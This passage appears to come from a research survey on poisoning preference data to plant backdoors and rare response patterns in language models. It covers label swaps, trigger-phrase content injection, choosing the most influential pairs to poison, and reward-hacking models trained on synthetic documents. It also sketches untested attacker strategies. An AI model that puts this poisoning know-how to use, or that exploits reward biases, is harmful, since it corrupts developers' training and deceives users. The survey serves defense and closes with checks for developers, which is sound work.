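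Even 7 percent is a high base rate for a pattern that a reward model might later reward. If a tenth of the prompts in a training pool were on the right topic, about 0.7 percent of all rollouts would contain the pattern. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, patterns began to spread rapidly once about 0.75 percent of rollouts earned a reward for them.

Fu and colleagues' content injection attack is a better test of a rare response pattern because supervised fine-tuning was clean, so the pattern had to come from the comparisons alone. Poisoned pairs made up 3 percent of the preference data. The table gives the number of times each subject appears in the 160,800 chosen responses of the original training set, and the increase in mentions, in percentage points, when the prompt contained the trigger phrase.

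| Subject | Mentions in the original chosen responses | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b | Yi-1.5-9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | 38 | 14.3 | 97.5 | 0.6 |
| Tesla | 56 | 5.6 | 64.8 | 0.4 |
| Immigration | 122 | 64.1 | 82.3 | 0.1 |
| Trump | 278 | 86.1 | 82.9 | 1.8 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that success may depend on how often a clean model mentions the subject. Llama-3-8b fits this, since it learned the two more common subjects much better, but Qwen-1.5-14b learned the rarest subject best. Yi-1.5-9b hardly learned any of them. Even when it was trained for up to five passes instead of one, the increase for Tesla and Trump stayed below 10 points.

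DPO can therefore take a subject that appears in fewer than one in 4,000 chosen responses and put it into nearly every answer to a triggered prompt.

### The claim that 0.5 percent is enough

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poisoning 0.5 percent of the data is enough to backdoor a DPO policy, while PPO requires at least 4 percent. They used the same harmlessness data and label-swapping method as Rando and Tramèr.

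The low figure depends on which pairs the attacker poisons. The researchers trained a policy with DPO on clean data. They then ranked all the pairs by how strongly that policy had learned to favor the chosen response, and poisoned the ones at the top. The table compares this selection with random selection for Llama 2 7B, using GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the triggered responses were, from 1 to 5.

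| Poisoned pairs | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the pairs at random had almost no effect. The longer preprint, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), reports that DPO and PPO both needed about 4 to 5 percent with randomly chosen pairs. The abstract therefore compares an attack on DPO that used carefully selected pairs with an attack on PPO that used random ones.

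The attack's effect also depends on the number of passes. After two passes, the selected 0.5 percent attack was barely distinguishable from the random one. The selected attack took five passes to match random poisoning at 4 percent, whereas Rando and Tramèr's threshold for PPO comes from a single pass.

The selection also requires access to the clean dataset and the developer's base model, and an annotator who contributes a few hundred comparisons has neither. Selecting pairs with a different model might not work. The most influential 0.5 percent of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22 percent, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either.

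In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann extended Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), and questioned the robustness of all four. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the choice among such methods makes only a moderate difference. In their alignment deterioration attack on Llama-2-7b, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 29.5 points under IPO and by 32.9 to 37.7 points under DPO and three other methods. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyze theoretically how many invented comparisons an attacker needs to enforce a chosen policy under RLHF and under DPO.

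### What the DPO results leave open

The experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues and by Baumann use prompt-side triggers. In a label swap, the attacker's preferred response is already in the dataset, and a language model generated it. The 0.5 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much poison it would take to teach a phrase that no model writes. The selection method doesn't apply directly either, because it ranks existing pairs and the attacker would have to write new ones.

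An unconditional response pattern might be easier to teach than the results without a trigger suggest. When Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped labels without adding a trigger, they had to poison about 25 percent of the pairs, even when they selected which pairs to poison. Such swaps contradict the clean comparisons, which train the policy to prefer the safer response on the same kinds of prompts. Clean comparisons wouldn't contradict a rare slogan in the same way, because hardly any of them contain it. But the policy would have to learn to use the slogan without a cue in the prompt, and the DPO experiments on injected content all provide such a cue.

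The most worrying combination seems to be untested. A developer could run DPO on a poisoned dataset, train a reward model on the same data and then continue with PPO or GRPO. DPO would make the policy sample the pattern some of the time, and the reward model would then give those samples a bonus, so an attacker who controls only the comparisons might get a rare pattern into the policy's outputs. The attacker would have to be able to write responses, not just choose between them.

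### Documents that describe the reward

A policy can also learn which patterns earn rewards by training on text that describes them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) first trained a model on documents describing invented biases of reward models. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The finished model also exploited biases that the second stage had left out.

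The held-out biases help separate the effects of the two stages. Later training never reinforced those patterns, so the model must have learned about them from the documents. Either stage could have made it willing to use that knowledge. Practice with some biases may have taught it a general habit of writing whatever reward models supposedly favor, and it had learned from the documents what else that included. Comparing this model with one trained only on the documents would measure the documents' own effect. A model trained on the exploits but not the documents would show how often the held-out patterns appear by chance.

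The no-sample argument still holds, but a pattern can become more likely without being sampled, because reinforcing one pattern changes the probability of others. The documents can link patterns that otherwise have nothing in common. For example, a model might treat a preference for one brand name and a preference for a certain kind of punctuation alike after training on documents that present both as ways to get a high score from a reward model.

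*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some idea of how the effect of poisoned documents changes over later training stages. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger produced the planted behavior at least once in 32 attempts on 0.2 percent of prompts after pretraining, 22.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2 percent after DPO and 20.0 percent after GRPO. The 22.5 percent figure implies an average rate of at least 0.8 percent per attempt on triggered prompts. At poisoning rates of 0.01 percent and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after GRPO. The experiments used a single random seed, so the small differences between later stages may be noise. The large rise after fine-tuning is a reason not to test only the pretrained model.

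The effects of different training stages are easier to separate if the experiment is designed for it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes test models that acquire an odd behavior from synthetic documents alone. A separate stage then trains them to deny it. Testing a model between the two stages shows the effect of the documents alone.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), the researchers also supplied the pattern beforehand. They gave a model knowledge of reward hacks through synthetic documents or its prompt, then trained it in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training pipeline. The model learned to use the hacks, and its misbehavior spread to situations unrelated to coding. The study shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern that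 the model got from text, but it provides little evidence about how often a policy would find the hacks unaided, because the researchers provided them.

A policy may learn only shallowly from documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find flaws. This training was meant to stop reward hacking from leading to broader misbehavior, but it failed. Documents could therefore be enough to make a policy try a pattern but not to control what it learns from the reward that follows.

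This route requires access to pretraining or fine-tuning documents, so an attacker who can only alter comparisons can't use it. An outsider might get that access by publishing text that developers later collect. Such an attacker could publish many web pages describing a reward model's preference for a phrase, and separately poison the comparisons to make the description true. Nobody appears to have tried these two attacks together.

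### Comparisons made from the policy's own outputs

Developers often build comparisons by sampling several responses from the policy and having people or another model rank them. A habit of the policy can then appear in the comparisons without an attacker putting it there. If the responses with the habit are also better in some other way, they rank higher, and the reward model may learn to reward the habit itself.

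In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate this with the word "AI". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a good response that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. The policy mentioned AI in 42.4 percent of its responses to such prompts and in 11.8 percent of its responses to other prompts. The researchers then sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst.

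In 41.2 percent of the pairs, only the chosen response mentioned AI, and in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. Human raters' choices showed a similar imbalance, at 36.1 percent and 1.3 percent. None of the labels were falsified. When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it preferred the version without the word "AI" 79.4 percent of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with the word in 76.9 percent of such pairs.

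PPO and DPO both raised the share of responses mentioning AI from 19.4 percent to 100 percent on a general set of prompts, so the behavior was not limited to prompts with "can you". Best-of-16 raised the share from 20 to 60 percent. In a version where mentioning AI didn't depend on the prompt, best-of-2 raised the rate from 45.4 to 65.0 percent, close to the 70 percent that perfect selection would give, and best-of-16 raised it to 97.2 percent.

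The comparisons are built from the policy's own samples, so they can contain a pattern only if the policy already writes it. The policy therefore doesn't have to discover the pattern later, when it is trained against the reward model. A pattern with a base rate of one in 100,000 has only about an 18 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20,480 responses, the number sampled in this experiment. So this route amplifies existing habits and doesn't introduce new patterns. Hahm and colleagues had to build the habit in through fine-tuning, and they leave open whether it would arise in ordinary training.

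The pattern can spread even if the reward model is clean. The researchers ran best-of-N with four outside reward models, all of which scored responses without the word higher when the content was otherwise similar. The selected responses still mostly contained the word, because those were the policy's better ones. When the researchers made the quality difference small, best-of-16 still raised the share of responses with the word from 11.0 to 33.2 percent, but the share didn't rise when they removed the difference entirely.

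Hahm and colleagues tested the effect of the biased comparisons alone by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, training reward models on the biased data and running PPO. At the checkpoint with the best responses, mentions of AI had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in the Qwen model and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the Llama model. Mentions didn't increase in either model when the reward model was unbiased, which suggests that the biased comparisons caused the increase.

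This experiment is unusually close to a response-side attack through comparisons alone, because the policy is clean and the bias exists only in the data. The bias had only a weak effect. Both policies already used the word in about a tenth of their responses, far more often than most attackers could expect of a slogan or a small brand. The result shows that biased comparisons can reinforce a common word, but not whether they can reinforce a rare one.

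An attacker could exploit this route with less access than most attacks require. An annotator who only picks between generated responses could look for a pattern that the policy already produces and consistently favor it. In a further test, a dataset of ordinary data in which 5 percent of pairs had the word only in the chosen response produced about as much amplification under best-of-N as the original biased dataset.

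The defenses that Hahm and colleagues tried reduced the gains in response quality. Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs barely slowed the word's spread until the fourth round. In the fifth, it suppressed much of the spread, but the responses also improved more slowly. Under PPO, two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the word to 59 and 67 percent, while a third design let it reach 100 percent. Quality improved much less with the first two than with the third.

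### Copying from the prompt

A policy that would never write a phrase on its own may still repeat it from the prompt. Policies easily learn to copy during reinforcement learning. In *SAGE* (2025), a policy trained to rewrite search queries tended to return the original query unchanged, and the researchers added a penalty to stop this.

The attacker can use this only if the prompts from the poisoned comparisons reappear in policy optimization. Suppose 212 prompts, or 0.5 percent of Rando and Tramèr's pool, each ask for a summary of a passage containing the rewarded phrase. If GRPO draws eight rollouts per prompt and the policy repeats the phrase in half of them, one pass produces about 850 rewarded examples. That is more than any winning pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main experiments had accumulated when exploitation began.

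But the policy may learn to repeat the phrase only when the prompt supplies it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles, with prompts that explained how to override the answer-checking program. The models overrode it nearly 100 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the explanation at test time, the behavior almost disappeared. A backdoor that depends on copying could fail in the same way, since ordinary users won't type the attacker's phrase. It is more likely to work if, during training, the policy starts using the phrase on prompts that don't contain it, because the reward model would then reinforce those uses too.

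### Stored demonstrations and other models' outputs

Some developers mix stored responses into reinforcement learning to help with tasks that the policy can't yet do. Suppose a GRPO group contains seven rollouts from the policy and one stored response with the planted pattern. If the stored response scores higher and the other seven scores are equal, the stored response has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, even though the policy never sampled it.

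How much the policy learns from this depends on how the developer weights the update. If the developer treats the stored response as an ordinary rollout, the update works much like imitation and can raise the probability of a pattern that started near zero. A developer who wants a correct estimate of the policy gradient instead multiplies the update by the response's probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the process that produced it. If those probabilities are one in a billion and one in ten, the factor is 10⁻⁸ and the update has almost no effect.

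Shen and colleagues replayed rare good guesses, but their model had sampled those guesses itself, so their result doesn't show whether a policy can pick up a pattern it has not sampled. Testing that would need a poisoned reward model and demonstrations that the policy didn't generate. An attacker who controls only the comparisons could supply these demonstrations if the developer takes them from the chosen responses.

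The pattern can also come from another language model. Developers often generate a student model's training responses with a stronger model and use a reward model to keep the best ones. If the stronger model writes the pattern in 1 percent of its responses and the backdoored reward model always prefers it, selecting the best of 32 responses to each prompt puts the pattern into about 28 percent of the new training data, however rarely the student writes it. The attacker still needs a pattern that the stronger model sometimes produces, but that model may write many things that the student doesn't.

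If the other model is biased, its outputs can pass on the bias without any selection. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on creative writing from a generator prompted to be biased against Muslims. After one pass, a measure of that bias had risen by 40 points, while the same model fine-tuned on writing from an unbiased generator stayed near its original level. The study describes the biased generator's text as benign, so a developer might see nothing wrong with it. Controlling the generator is a different attack from poisoning comparisons, but the two could reinforce the same bias.

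### Base rates and checks

The rates below come from different models, patterns and measures, so they show what is possible and shouldn't be used to rank the routes. "Comparisons alone" means the attacker can alter or add preference pairs but has no other access.

| Route | Could comparisons alone do it? | Base rate it could produce | Developer's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | Yes, if the developer reuses them | From 0.3% to 31% in the brand and sentiment attacks | Search the responses for unusual repeated content, then sample the fine-tuned policy |
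| DPO before reinforcement learning | Yes, if the attacker can write responses | 7% and 30% on new prompts with a topic trigger; from almost none to nearly all with a trigger phrase | Sample the policy again after DPO, including prompts on sensitive topics |
| Documents about the reward | No | At least 0.8% per attempt on triggered prompts in one pretraining attack | Search documents for claims about what earns reward, and test after every stage |
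| The policy's own outputs | They can amplify an existing habit but can't create one | The existing rate, such as the 10% that rose to 21% in a clean policy | Compare how often a feature appears in chosen and rejected responses |
| Copying from the prompt | Yes, if the developer reuses the prompts | Up to nearly 100% with the pattern in the prompt, possibly near zero without it | Use fresh prompts, and measure the pattern on prompts that don't contain it |
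| Demonstrations in reinforcement learning | Yes, if they come from the chosen responses | Unmeasured; one stored response in a group of eight makes up 12.5% of the examples | Record where each response came from, and score the demonstrations separately |
| Another model's outputs | They can bias the selection, but the other model must write the pattern | Up to about N times the other model's rate in the selected data | Sample the other model, and test the student's behavior as well as the text |

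Searching the data works best for fixed strings and names. For a tone or an opinion, developers have to test the policy's behavior and repeat the test after each stage that could have changed the base rate.
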